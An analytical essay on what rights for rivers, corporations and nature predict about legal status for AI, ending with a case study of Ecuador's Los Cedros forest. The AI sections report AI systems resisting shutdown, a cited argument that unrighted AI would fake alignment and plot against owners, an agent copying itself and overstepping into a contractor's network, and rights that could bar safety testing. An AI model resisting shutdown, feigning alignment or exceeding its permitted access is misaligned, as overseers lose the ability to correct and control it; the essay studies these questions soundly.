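# What the record of rights for nature, animals and corporations predicts about legal status for AI

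## What a legal status is and how it can change what companies do

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons from birth. Companies, universities, cities and states are legal persons too, because the law makes them so. In the past two decades, legislatures and courts have also given rights to rivers, forests and, in Ecuador, nature as a whole. By 2025, around 40 freshwater systems had legal rights of some kind, according to *Granting legal rights to rivers fails to halt pollution, SEI report warns* (Reissland Lichman, 2026). The law has mostly not treated AI systems as legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law had ruled on the matter, it classed AI systems as objects for which some person is responsible.

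People disagree about whether AI systems should be given a legal status, meaning any rule of law that makes an entity a holder of rights, duties or legal powers. Much of the dispute is factual and concerns what developers (the companies that train AI systems) and deployers (the people and companies that use them) would do if their systems had one. Some expect less care, some expect better treatment of the systems, and some expect no difference. Rivers and corporations have had legal statuses long enough to leave a record.

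### What legal personhood contains

Lawyers have traditionally treated anything that holds a right or a duty as a person and everything else as a thing. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the Orthodox View and argues that it explains too little. Slaves in the American South, for example, were things for most legal purposes but persons when they faced a criminal charge. Kurki instead describes personhood as a bundle of parts, some of which an entity can hold without the rest. The parts include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being property, access to the courts, the power to make contracts, and responsibility for crimes and harms.

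A baby, a company and a river can all be legal persons, but with different rights and duties. A baby can own a house, nobody can own her, and if someone injures her she can sue through a guardian, a person or body authorised to act in law for an entity that cannot act for itself. She cannot sign a contract, and no court will hold her responsible for anything. A company can sign contracts and must pay damages, but it has owners, who can sell it or wind it up. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* says that the Whanganui River "has all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", but it leaves existing private property rights in the river and rights to its water unchanged, so the river did not gain ownership of its water by becoming a legal person.

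A legal status that sounds generous can also have little effect. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, but Kurki observes that if a driver ran one over, the compensation would presumably go to the robot's owner.

The question "should AI be a legal person?" is too broad for its answer to predict what companies would do, because legal personhood can include different rights and duties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a more specific status, the "Chartered Autonomous Entity", for AI agents that pursue goals on their own. Such an entity would have rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. The right to perpetuity affects whether a developer may delete the system, while the right to property affects whether there would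 be any money for an injured person to collect. A legislature could grant either right without the other, and developers would have different reasons to react to each.

Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in a river case is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. A parliament can abolish that person without abolishing the river. Whether or not they are right, a river's status works by changing which people have a say over it. The comparison with AI is weaker here because an AI system might one day make its own decisions in law, which no river can do.

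### Whom a status serves

A protective status is one that lawmakers create to protect the entity that holds it. An instrumental status is one they create because it is useful to the people behind the entity. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, similarly distinguishes "inherent" from "instrumental" reasons for personhood. The clearest account of why the difference matters is Moore (1974), *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a review of Christopher Stone's essay on rights for nature. Moore pointed out that a corporation's power to sue and be sued in its own name benefits its owners, because it limits what they can lose and saves everyone from naming hundreds of shareholders in a lawsuit. Giving the same power to a forest would benefit people whose interests oppose those of the forest's owner.

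This difference should affect behaviour. Businesspeople set up companies without prompting, and they will probably find uses for the form that legislators never intended. A mining firm has little reason to welcome legal status for a river, and strong reasons to fight it in court or wait for officials to stop enforcing it.

AI could receive either kind of status. A law against deleting AI systems, passed for the systems' own sake, would restrict developers much as a river's rights restrict a mine. A law making an AI system liable for its own accidents might benefit developers. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, even if the car owns nothing to pay them with.

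### Standing and guardians

Standing is the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes it as a requirement that the plaintiff be the proper party, with a sufficient stake in the case. Under the modern test, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a favourable ruling must be likely to remedy it.

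Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) explains why rivers do badly under rules like this. Suppose a mill's pollution of a stream costs 100 downstream landowners a total of $10,000 a year. Each loses $100, which is too little to go to court over. The landowners may also depend on the mill for their living. In an 1895 Californian case, the court refused to stop a lumber mill's pollution because the downstream landowners, most of whom depended on the mill's business, had not complained.

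Stone therefore proposed three tests for whether a thing holds legal rights. It must be able to start legal actions at its own behest, the court must take injury to *it* into account, and the remedy must run to *its* benefit. Access to court is not enough, as a second set of numbers shows. The mill does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream itself, but the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000. Suppose cleaner equipment would cost the mill $6,000 a year, a figure that is not in Stone. If the landowners sue, the mill pays them $3,000 and keeps polluting, because that is cheaper. If someone sues for the stream and can claim the full $10,000, the mill buys the equipment. But if that person wins only every other year, the mill expects to pay an average of $5,000 a year, and polluting is cheaper again. The same legal right therefore leads the mill either to buy the equipment or to keep polluting,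 depending on how reliably someone enforces it.

That someone is the guardian, a role Stone modelled on the people whom courts appoint to manage the affairs of adults who can no longer do so themselves. The Whanganui's guardian is an office of two people. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the state. Both office-holders must act in the river's interests, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

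Moore doubted that guardians would add much, because a court would want a guardian with a real stake and the means to argue well, and such a person could probably have sued anyway. The guardian would defend the river by describing what it does for human beings, so the judge would still be weighing one set of human interests against another. This is a good objection wherever the law already lets citizens' groups sue polluters. It is weaker where each loss is too small to litigate or the neighbours all work at the mill. It also doesn't address Stone's point about damages, and in the arithmetic above the size of the claim changed the mill's decision.

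### How a status reaches a company's decisions

A new plaintiff is one route from a legal status to a company's conduct. There are at least four others.

Mines, dams and factories need permits from the state, and a river's rights may give an official grounds to refuse one or a judge grounds to cancel it. A firm that loses its permit cannot simply pay damages and carry on. Officials who make decisions affecting the Whanganui River under certain statutes must "recognise and provide for" its status and explain in writing how they did so, although they keep their discretion. Verfassungsblog (2024) reported that mining operations in Ecuador's Los Cedros forest stopped within a month after the Constitutional Court ruled in the forest's favour.

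Liability can move from one party to another, as it does under limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose at most what they invested. If the party that becomes liable is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, nobody with money has much reason to prevent that harm.

A legal status may also give its holder a defence against regulation. The US Supreme Court declared in the 1880s that corporations are "persons" under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Citizens United* (2010), it struck down restrictions on their election spending as a violation of free speech. Kurki notes that European law typically gives business corporations no such rights, although they are legal persons there too, so a company can evidently have commercial rights without constitutional ones.

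Finally, a new legal status may change what the public expects of companies. Stone thought people resist giving a thing rights until they can value it for itself, but find it hard to value it for itself until it has rights. If a new status breaks that circle, customers and employees may start to put pressure on a company without a court's involvement. This route is the hardest to document because it leaves no court judgment or cancelled licence.

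A legal status can raise or lower what a company pays for the harm it causes. New plaintiffs and permits that are open to challenge raise that cost, while a transfer of liability or a constitutional defence can lower it. Changed expectations might do either, and could lower it if people came to blame the machine instead of its maker.

### Four stages

A legal status must pass through four stages to change what a company does. The first is adoption, when a legislature, a court or the voters create the status. The second is legal challenge, which the status must survive. The third is enforcement, which happens if someone invokes the status and a court or agency acts on it. The last is a change in conduct, when the party bound by the status acts differently from how it would have acted without it.

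The adoption of a legal status is easy to count and gets most of the attention, but it poorly predicts whether the status is implemented or achieves its purpose. *Rights of Nature in Global Perspective* (Arreaga-Vicuña, Blum-Moarry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six countries and concluded that implementation depends less on declaring personhood than on guardians, standing and remedies that someone can enforce. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (2026), on Bangladesh and Colombia, also describes legal recognition as a starting point that does not by itself ensure implementation. Relatively few studies have asked whether these laws improved the environment, according to Inside Climate News' *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems*.

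Enforcement also doesn't show that the last stage, a change in what companies do, has been reached. A court can order a clean-up, and a ministry can respond with a plan and progress reports while the dredgers keep working. A cautious company may also change its plans because it expects a lawsuit, so an absence of lawsuits does not prove that a status failed. The health of the river is an imperfect measure too, because one mill may clean up while farms upstream undo the benefit. The mill's response is the relevant evidence for how AI developers would respond to a new status.

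### Compared with what?

The definition of the last stage contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that directly, and comparing conduct before and after the change in status can mislead. In an invented example, a mill discharges 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river. Parliament makes the river a legal person, and five years later the mill discharges 60 tonnes a year. The drop alone doesn't show that the new status caused it. A better comparison is with a similar mill on a similar river nearby, to which parliament gave no status.

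| | Before | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill on the river that became a person | 100 tonnes | 60 tonnes | −40 |
| Mill on the river that did not | 100 tonnes | 65 tonnes | −35 |

Both mills were cutting their waste anyway, perhaps because new machinery had become cheaper. The best estimate of the status's effect is therefore the difference between the two changes, which is 5 tonnes, not 40. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It can also reveal an effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss. If the first mill's waste had risen to 110 tonnes while the second's rose to 150, looking at the first mill alone would suggest that the law did nothing, even though it had prevented 40 tonnes of waste.

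The comparison is reliable only if waste from the two mills was following the same trend before the law changed. That may not be true, because campaigners tend to choose a river in crisis, or one with determined defenders who might have won improvements without any new status. The change in one river's status must also not affect the other river. If the first mill's owner moves production to the unprotected river, waste there rises and the status looks more effective than it was.

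Studies of ordinary pollution law have found mixed effects. In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, Keiser and Shapiro (2019) found that the share of American waters safe for fishing grew by 12 percentage points between 1972, when the Act was passed, and 2001. They credit the Act's $650 billion in grants for sewage treatment with only some of the fall in pollution. In *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India*, Greenstone and Hanna (2014) used difference-in-differences and found that India's rules on air pollution had brought substantial improvements, while its rules on water pollution had no measurable benefit. They suspected that public demand for clean air had led officials to enforce the air rules effectively.

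There is seldom a closely matched case without legal personhood to compare a new legal person with, so estimates of the status's effect usually rest on an informed judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The evaluation of Los Cedros published by Verfassungsblog, based on site visits and interviews, concluded that without the ruling the forest would in all likelihood have become a mine, as others in the region did. Those forests are a rough comparison group, and how good a one depends on whether they had similar deposits and companies equally determined to mine them. The timing also supports the conclusion, since the mining operation stopped in the month after the ruling and a gradual trend would be unlikely to stop it so abruptly.

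## What people predict legal status would do to AI developers and deployers

No AI system has held its own legal status for long enough to allow a comparison like the one between Los Cedros and the forests around it, so claims about how legal status would affect AI developers and deployers are predictions. Six come up repeatedly, and they conflict in places, partly because the people making them have different kinds of legal person in mind.

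Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons from natural ones. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. Natural persons, so far only humans, exist before the law recognizes them, and their basic rights rest on what they are. A company-like status for AI would mainly change who owns money and who pays for harm, while a human-like status would limit what a developer may do to the system itself.

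### Less care, because the AI pays

The liability-shield prediction is that developers and deployers would place risky activity in AI legal persons and take less care. Brakel (2026) makes this argument in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. A firm would set up an AI entity much as it might set up a foreign subsidiary, have the entity take decisions too risky for the firm itself, and let it fail when something went wrong.

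Suppose an AI system that trades electricity has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. A company that must pay for the damage would buy the safeguard. If the company instead moves the trading into an AI legal person with $10 million in assets, the most it can lose is that $10 million. Its expected cost falls to $100,000 a year, so the safeguard now costs more than it saves.

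Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects a similar result even if no company plans it. Courts would find it harder to apply product-liability law to AI systems, including when a developer had been negligent. They would also have to decide whether the responsible entity was the underlying model or the chatbot people used to access it. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to corporate rights and warn that robot rights could put companies beyond the reach of the law.

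At least one deployer has already tried to shift responsibility to its AI. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) recounts a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot answering its customers' questions was legally distinct from the airline and had to answer for what it did. The airline lost, but it would have had a stronger case if the law had recognized the chatbot as a legal entity.

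Companies can already put risky work into an ordinary subsidiary, which weakens this prediction. Even Ohio's House Bill 469, which would forbid AI personhood, would protect parent companies from liability for AI-related harm unless there is evidence of intentional malfeasance, according to Ehrett. Companies would therefore have little reason to use an AI legal person unless it was cheaper to set up than a subsidiary, harder for a court to disregard when assigning liability, or able to free developers from liability for their own negligence.

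### Safer systems, because the AI has something to lose

Other scholars expect the same legal form to make AI safer to deploy, because AI systems able to own property, make contracts and face lawsuits would respond to legal incentives.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the possibility that companies will build AI systems with human-level abilities and goals that humans do not share. They think existing law would trap humans and these systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving such systems the basic private-law rights to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue over injuries.

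Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other is peaceful (5 against 3) or attacks (1 against 0). Now suppose the two sides can trade under enforceable contracts, and years of trade raise the value of peace from 3 to 7. A side that expects peace then has no reason to attack, but a side that expects an attack still does. On these numbers, rights make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they don't guarantee that both sides will expect it.

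Everyday accidents raise a more practical problem, which is working out which AI was responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story. A user lets an AI agent improve her home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to route the connection that way.

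Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace AI actions to humans who can be held responsible, which they call "thin" identification. But they don't think this is enough, because even a careful owner cannot predict or review everything an agent does without losing the benefit of having one. When a Walmart employee murders people, the law may hold Walmart liable, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime.

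Punishing an AI agent requires identifying the right one. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want exactly the same things and don't mind which of them gets caught, courts have to treat them as one. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair, so courts would need to know which copies share goals, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identification.

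Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Anyone suing over the internet connection would sue the A-corp, whichever copy of the AI made the decision. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count as the A-corp's own only with that certificate. The manager could give other agents limited permission to act. Because the A-corp would own the computing power and money that its agents needed, a manager that let in an agent with different goals could lose both. Managers would therefore vet and audit their subordinates, and A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. A lawsuit would threaten the same resources, so the agents in charge would take precautions whether or not they cared about the law.

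The argument requires AI systems to pursue goals and adjust to penalties, but not to be conscious. To persuade sceptics, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and see how real language models respond. Such responses are evidence that models can take a stated penalty into account, but weaker evidence about an agent that has been working for months and must discover the penalty for itself. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI system affects it the way a fine affects a person, and thinks nobody yet knows whether it does.

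Like the electricity trader, the A-corp could cause more damage than it can pay for. If it owns only $10 million, it has as little financial reason as the parent company did to spend $2 million on a safeguard against a $500 million accident. Its managers might buy the safeguard anyway, because they would lose the computing power they run on if the A-corp went bankrupt. Otherwise, the A-corp would need more assets or compulsory insurance. The A-corp could therefore support either the liability-shield or the AI-incentive prediction, depending on how much money the law required it to hold.

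Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption of A-corps would be insufficient and that the law would have to require them. People who make or use AI agents may be held liable for those agents and so, other things equal, would prefer them to be hard to trace.

### Systems that developers may not switch off

The shutdown prediction is that rights for AI would stop developers from switching off, altering or deleting their systems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four people who have voiced some version of this worry: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute.

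Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI would put society on a slope towards human disempowerment. Hoel's reason, given most directly in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), is that rights inherently mean a loss of control, because their purpose is freedom from control. He expects some AI systems to use whatever rights they receive to press for more. Unlike a river, they could argue for themselves, and people would sympathise with them more readily than with a company. They could also copy themselves, so if they had the vote they would soon outnumber human voters.

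Supporters of AI rights can agree that legal status would restrict developers, and welcome the restriction. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for a right against all external interference to which an AI system has not consented. It argues that a system without such rights has reason to fake agreement with human values and plot against its owners. A right that broad would appear to rule out switching a system off or retraining it without its consent. It might also rule out safety testing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), notes that exposing a system to hypothetical situations to see how it responds might count as a violation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, mentions that political rights might forbid intrusive monitoring and deceptive tests.

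Alexander and Simon reply that the law would permit an off-switch even for an AI system with fundamental rights. If the system is a legal person like a company, the state could dissolve it, as it can dissolve the corporations it creates. If the system is a natural person, they assume it has a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life. But they argue that a developer who suspends a system and saves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state restricts its liberty without ending its existence. The law routinely restricts human liberty through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, provided that it follows a fair procedure. A court would weigh the system's liberty against humans' right to protection from catastrophic harm. Alexander and Simon conclude that the law would allow suspension in almost every scenario that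 matters for safety, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

They also question whether shutdown would be harder with rights than without them. A developer has no paperwork to complete before shutting down a system without rights, but a powerful system that expects deletion may resist. The same system might accept a temporary suspension if it had rights. Like the AI-incentive prediction, this part of the reply depends on AI systems responding to their legal position.

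The legal reply is persuasive about dangerous systems. But developers also retire systems because newer ones are better or cheaper to run, and in those cases no human right to safety weighs against the old system's rights. A developer could often comply by saving the old model and leaving it off, though an indefinite suspension would be harder to justify than a brief one. Retraining is harder to reconcile with the system's rights. Alexander and Simon suggest that the right to continued existence might include keeping a persistent state and a single, intact identity, and retraining may change both. If the prediction is right, the effect should be largest where a developer wants to alter or delete a harmless system.

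### Better treatment of the systems themselves

People who think AI systems may have interests of their own see some of the same restrictions as benefits. They predict that legal status would make developers treat AI systems better in training, testing and retirement. Brakel, who opposes AI personhood, reports the Sentience Institute's argument for it, which is that legal rights increased the wellbeing of groups that had lacked power and would probably do the same for other sentient beings.

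In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel points out that AI systems are property by default, so he thinks the first ones with a serious claim to personhood will most likely be disposable property. In his example, keeping such a system running costs perhaps $10 a month, and he thinks it would be heinous to delete it on the excuse that this was *probably* fine. Legal status could change the owner's decision by giving a guardian grounds to object. Schwitzgebel also considers options short of full rights, such as animal-like rights and rights weighted by how likely the system is to be a person.

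Developers have already done some of what legal status is predicted to make them do. According to Arbel and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its Claude models, partly because of the safety risks that arise when models try to avoid shutdown. Users also apply pressure. In early 2026 some of them campaigned against OpenAI's replacement of its 4o model, calling the decision cruel, and more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet. Better treatment would count as an effect of legal status only if it went beyond what developers do anyway for such reasons.

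Better treatment may also be possible without personhood. Alexander and Simon observe that many countries protect animals through welfare laws without making them legal persons, and a legislature could regulate the treatment of AI in the same way. Legal status might also lead developers to build different systems. Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have minimal capacity for consciousness. If rights depended on consciousness, a developer could avoid the expense of respecting them by building such networks. That would prevent suffering without improving the treatment of any conscious system.

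### Rights as a defence against regulation

An AI legal person would need someone to look after its interests. Ehrett expects this to be its developer, since a model cannot exist apart from the hardware it runs on. The developer could then appeal to the public on behalf of "helpless" systems whenever a regulator threatened them. It would thus fill a role that Stone's proposal gave to a guardian who would oppose the company involved, in his case a mill.

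That is one way to reach the regulation-shield prediction, that companies would invoke the rights of AI systems to defeat regulation of their products. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* also predicts that companies will demand "AI rights" to entrench their own power. Brakel suggests that AI systems could bring the lawsuits themselves. If they had free-speech rights, he expects they would challenge even modest rules, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and would sometimes win. Hoel thinks no legislature would need to grant AI such rights, because an AI system that ran an American company could use all the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections.

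AI companies already claim free-speech protection without any special status for AI. Stanger and Schneier describe a pattern in which companies call a chatbot's output protected speech when a state or a plaintiff challenges it, and blame the machine or the user when it causes harm. Character.AI, a chatbot company, argued in a lawsuit over a boy's suicide that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept the argument at that stage of the case.

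Making AI a separate legal person with free-speech rights would make it easier for a company to argue both that an AI's words are protected speech and that the company isn't responsible for them. At present, a company making both arguments has to explain why the words are its own speech but not its own responsibility. If the AI were the speaker, the company could say that the protected words were the AI's. Stanger and Schneier's proposed rule would prevent this by making companies liable for the output of any automated system they build or deploy, unless a human adopted the output as their own.

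### No difference at all

One prediction is that legal status would not change what developers do, because opponents would block or repeal it, or officials would not enforce it. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, support the first part of this prediction. They conclude from the case law that courts are unlikely to make AI systems legal persons without explicit legislation. Judges would first want to see AI systems playing accepted social roles over a long period, and European rules on data, liability and cybersecurity tend to work against the change. The European Parliament raised the possibility of "electronic persons" in a 2017 resolution, but Ehrett notes that many technologists objected and that the idea has not returned in later resolutions.

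Legislatures may also forbid AI personhood, as Idaho and Utah have done. Liebman (2026), who discusses both states' laws in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls such a backlash "virtually inevitable" while campaigns for new legal persons continue. Owners also have a reason to resist rights that restrict how they use their property, as *Against Coercion* concedes.

These arguments are strongest for a protective status. An instrumental one could have support from the companies it applies to. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, and Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a company-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. Ehrett argues that the campaign for chimpanzees' rights was marginal, while a campaign for AI rights could have far more capital behind it. Judges' reluctance also matters less if a legislature acts. The record of rivers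 is a better guide than the case law about AI to whether officials would then enforce the new status.

### What would count as evidence

The predictions concern a change in conduct, so each needs a comparison with similar companies to which the status does not apply.

| Prediction | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability-shield | Companies move risky work into AI legal persons with few assets and spend less on preventing harm | Companies ignore the new form, or use it and spend as much on safety as before |
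| AI-incentive | AI agents with assets at stake cause less unlawful harm, and deployers trust them with more work | Agents with assets at stake cause as much harm as similar agents without them |
| Shutdown | Developers delay or abandon shutdowns, deletions and retraining that they would otherwise have carried out | Developers suspend, delete and retrain systems as readily as before |
| Welfare | Developers change how they train, test and retire systems, beyond what other developers do voluntarily | Developers with and without the legal duty treat their systems alike |
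| Regulation-shield | Companies plead the rights of AI systems, and courts weaken or strike down rules as a result | Courts reject the plea, or companies would have won with their own corporate rights |
| No-effect | Conduct stays the same because the status fails at adoption, legal challenge or enforcement | Companies subject to the status behave differently for a sustained period |

More than one of the predictions in the table could be right. For example, a legislature might create AI-run companies that work as liability shields, while a law against deleting AI systems goes unenforced.

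None of the six predictions above is stated with a probability. Ehrett writes that effects are "likely", Novelli and colleagues that court recognition is "unlikely", and Liebman that a backlash is "virtually inevitable". Brakel cites a June 2026 poll by the news outlet The Center Square and the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, in which 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be "treated as a tool controlled by humans", and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. This gives some support to the idea that a legislature would hesitate to adopt a human-like status, but the poll measured what voters wanted, not what developers would do under such a status.

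## Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature and the Los Cedros forest

Ecuador is the only country whose national constitution gives rights to nature. Anyone there may go to court to enforce them, and since 2019 the Constitutional Court has ruled against mining companies, ministries and a city government. If a protective status can change what companies do, the change should be visible in Ecuador. It is visible in one forest, Los Cedros, which two mining companies left after a 2021 ruling, but it is much harder to find across the country.

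### What the constitution grants

Nearly two-thirds of Ecuadorian voters approved the constitution in September 2008. As Cepeda-Hanley explains in *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, the constitution gives nature the right to exist, to maintain and regenerate itself, and to be restored after damage. Any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce these rights, even if the damage has not affected them. This removes the obstacle Stone identified, that people's losses may be too small to sue over. But the constitution appoints no guardian who must sue on nature's behalf, so enforcement depends on people willing to spend their own time and money.

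The text also gave judges little guidance. Every road and farm disturbs some ecosystem, and the same constitution protects property and allows mining, even in protected forests. The legislature never passed a law on how to weigh these competing interests, so the courts had to decide.

### A slow start in the courts

The first ruling for nature came in 2011. A state road project in the province of Loja was dumping rubble into the Vilcabamba River, and the provincial court ordered the local government to stop the dumping and plan a clean-up. According to Cepeda-Hanley, the local government largely ignored the ruling.

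*How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature* (Kauffman and Martin, 2023) counts 55 lawsuits that invoked nature's rights by the end of 2022. In the early years, citizens' groups mostly lost, and their lawsuits became less frequent. The state invoked nature's rights when this suited its own purposes, and it always won, in courts that many people thought depended on the president. In 2015, for instance, the environment ministry won a ruling that a shrimp farmer had to leave an endangered mangrove ecosystem, even though he would lose property. Courts typically held that a project that followed the official procedures could not violate nature's rights, which protected companies with permits. In 2013, a provincial court applied that reasoning to the Condor Mirador copper mine, the country's first and largest open-pit mine.

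Cepeda-Hanley writes that Vilcabamba was the only decision in nature's favour under President Rafael Correa, who governed from 2007 to 2017. That can only be true of citizens' lawsuits, since the shrimp case falls within the same years.

The wording of the constitution stayed the same after that, but the judges changed. In 2018, following a referendum, a transitional council dismissed all nine members of the Constitutional Court for lack of independence and conflicts of interest. A new court took office in January 2019. Half of the 55 lawsuits date from the next three years or so, and Kauffman and Martin report that the claimants, who included Indigenous communities, mayors and campaign groups, usually won. The share of cases that reached the Constitutional Court rose from 38% before 2018 to 63% from 2019. This increase matters because the Court can select cases to set precedents that bind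 everyone. That selection also makes the win rate hard to interpret, since judges who want to develop a doctrine will tend to pick cases that let them do so.

Permits became a weaker defence under the new doctrine. In 2019, a provincial court ruled that a hydropower concession violated the rights of the Piatúa River, even though the project had a licence and an environmental impact assessment. The river's flow had fallen to less than a tenth of its original level. The Constitutional Court later accepted that a licensed project can still violate the rights of nature.

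It also gave judges something to measure. The national water authority had approved a plan to divert 440 litres a second from the Aquepi River to irrigate crops. In 2021, the Court held that diverting this much in the dry season would disrupt the river's ecosystem, and it set out how officials should measure such a limit, which they can do before anyone builds a canal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the river falls to 600 litres a second in dry months and its ecosystem needs 300. Taking 440 would leave 160 and violate the river's rights, while taking 250 would leave 350 and be lawful.

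In other rulings, the court ordered Quito to restore the Monjas River and struck from the environmental code a clause that permitted unspecified "productive activities" in mangroves. It also extended nature's rights to individual wild animals, in a case about a monkey called Estrellita.

### The Los Cedros ruling

Los Cedros is a cloud forest between the Chocó region and the Andes, home to more than 200 species at high risk of extinction, including the spectacled bear and a kind of spider monkey. The state made it a protected forest in 1994, but in 2017 approved copper and gold concessions covering two-thirds of it for the state mining company, ENAMI, and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone. The companies began exploring under a type of permit that the law reserves for projects with little environmental impact. The most detailed account of the case is *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024),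 by New York University's More Than Human Life (MOTH) Project, which both researches and promotes rights of nature.

The nearby municipality of Cotacachi sued on the forest's behalf in November 2018. It lost within a month, then won on appeal in June 2019. The appeal court based its ruling on the state's failure to consult local people and did not examine the rights of nature. ENAMI took the case to the Constitutional Court and lost on broader grounds on 10 November 2021.

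The defendants had argued that exploration would do only minor damage. The Court applied the precautionary principle. If an activity might wipe out a species, destroy an ecosystem or permanently alter natural cycles, and scientists are uncertain whether it will, the state must act before the damage occurs. Kauffman and Martin explain that this shifts the burden of proof to mining companies, which must show they will do no harm. The municipality would have struggled to win if it had needed to prove harm before there was a mine to study. The Court cancelled the permits and banned all extraction in the forest.

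The court also issued several orders, most of them to the environment ministry. The NYU researchers, who visited the forest in 2022 and 2024, scored compliance with each order. On their scale, 5 means full compliance, 3 means compliance with notable problems, and 2 means no compliance.

| Order | Who had to act | Score | Position in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forest, remove infrastructure and replant | ENAMI and Cornerstone | 5 | Both companies had gone, and the forest was regrowing without replanting |
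| Carry out no harmful activity in the forest | Everyone | 4 | No mining, but three small ranches inside the boundary |
| Write a management plan with the required contents | Environment ministry | 4 | Published in November 2022 |
| Involve local communities and scientists in the plan | Environment ministry | 3 | Ten communities took part, but the plan remained mostly unimplemented |
| Train the officials who issue permits | Environment ministry | 3 | One day of training, held late |
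| Inspect the forest every quarter for a year | Ombudsman | 3 | Three visits in nearly two years |
| Take all other measures needed to preserve the forest | Environment ministry | 2 | Nothing beyond the plan |
| Rewrite the rules for environmental permits within a year | Environment ministry | 2 | No new rules reported |

The companies' departure in the month after the ruling is well documented. In 2023, inspectors from the state ombudsman's office found no sign of them, although the inspectors reached only three of the five sites where the companies had worked. Staff at the research station, who monitor the forest with camera traps, recorded no company activity either. But leaving cost the companies less than abandoning a working mine would have, because they had little infrastructure to remove. They had cut trails, set up temporary camps and collected samples of rock, soil and water.

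The ministry did worst on orders to change how it worked. It consulted ten communities about the management plan, up from three for a 2015 draft, but by mid-2024 it had carried out none of the plan's action items. A committee of residents and others meant to monitor the ministry ended its term without producing a report because its members disagreed about mining. Some people in those communities had worked for ENAMI and Cornerstone. A committee to manage the forest jointly never began operating. The research station's team of twelve did most of the daily protection. They say they are far too few, and illegal gold mining is spreading in Ecuador.

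The scores probably differ partly because some orders are easier to check than others. Anyone who walks through the forest can see whether an exploration crew has left, but it is much harder to tell whether an official gives an ecosystem proper weight when issuing a permit. An AI developer's treatment of its systems would be even harder to observe, because it takes place on computers the developer controls.

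### Would the forest have escaped mining anyway?

The forest had several other legal protections. Its status as a reserve was not enough to stop the state from approving the concessions 23 years after creating the reserve.

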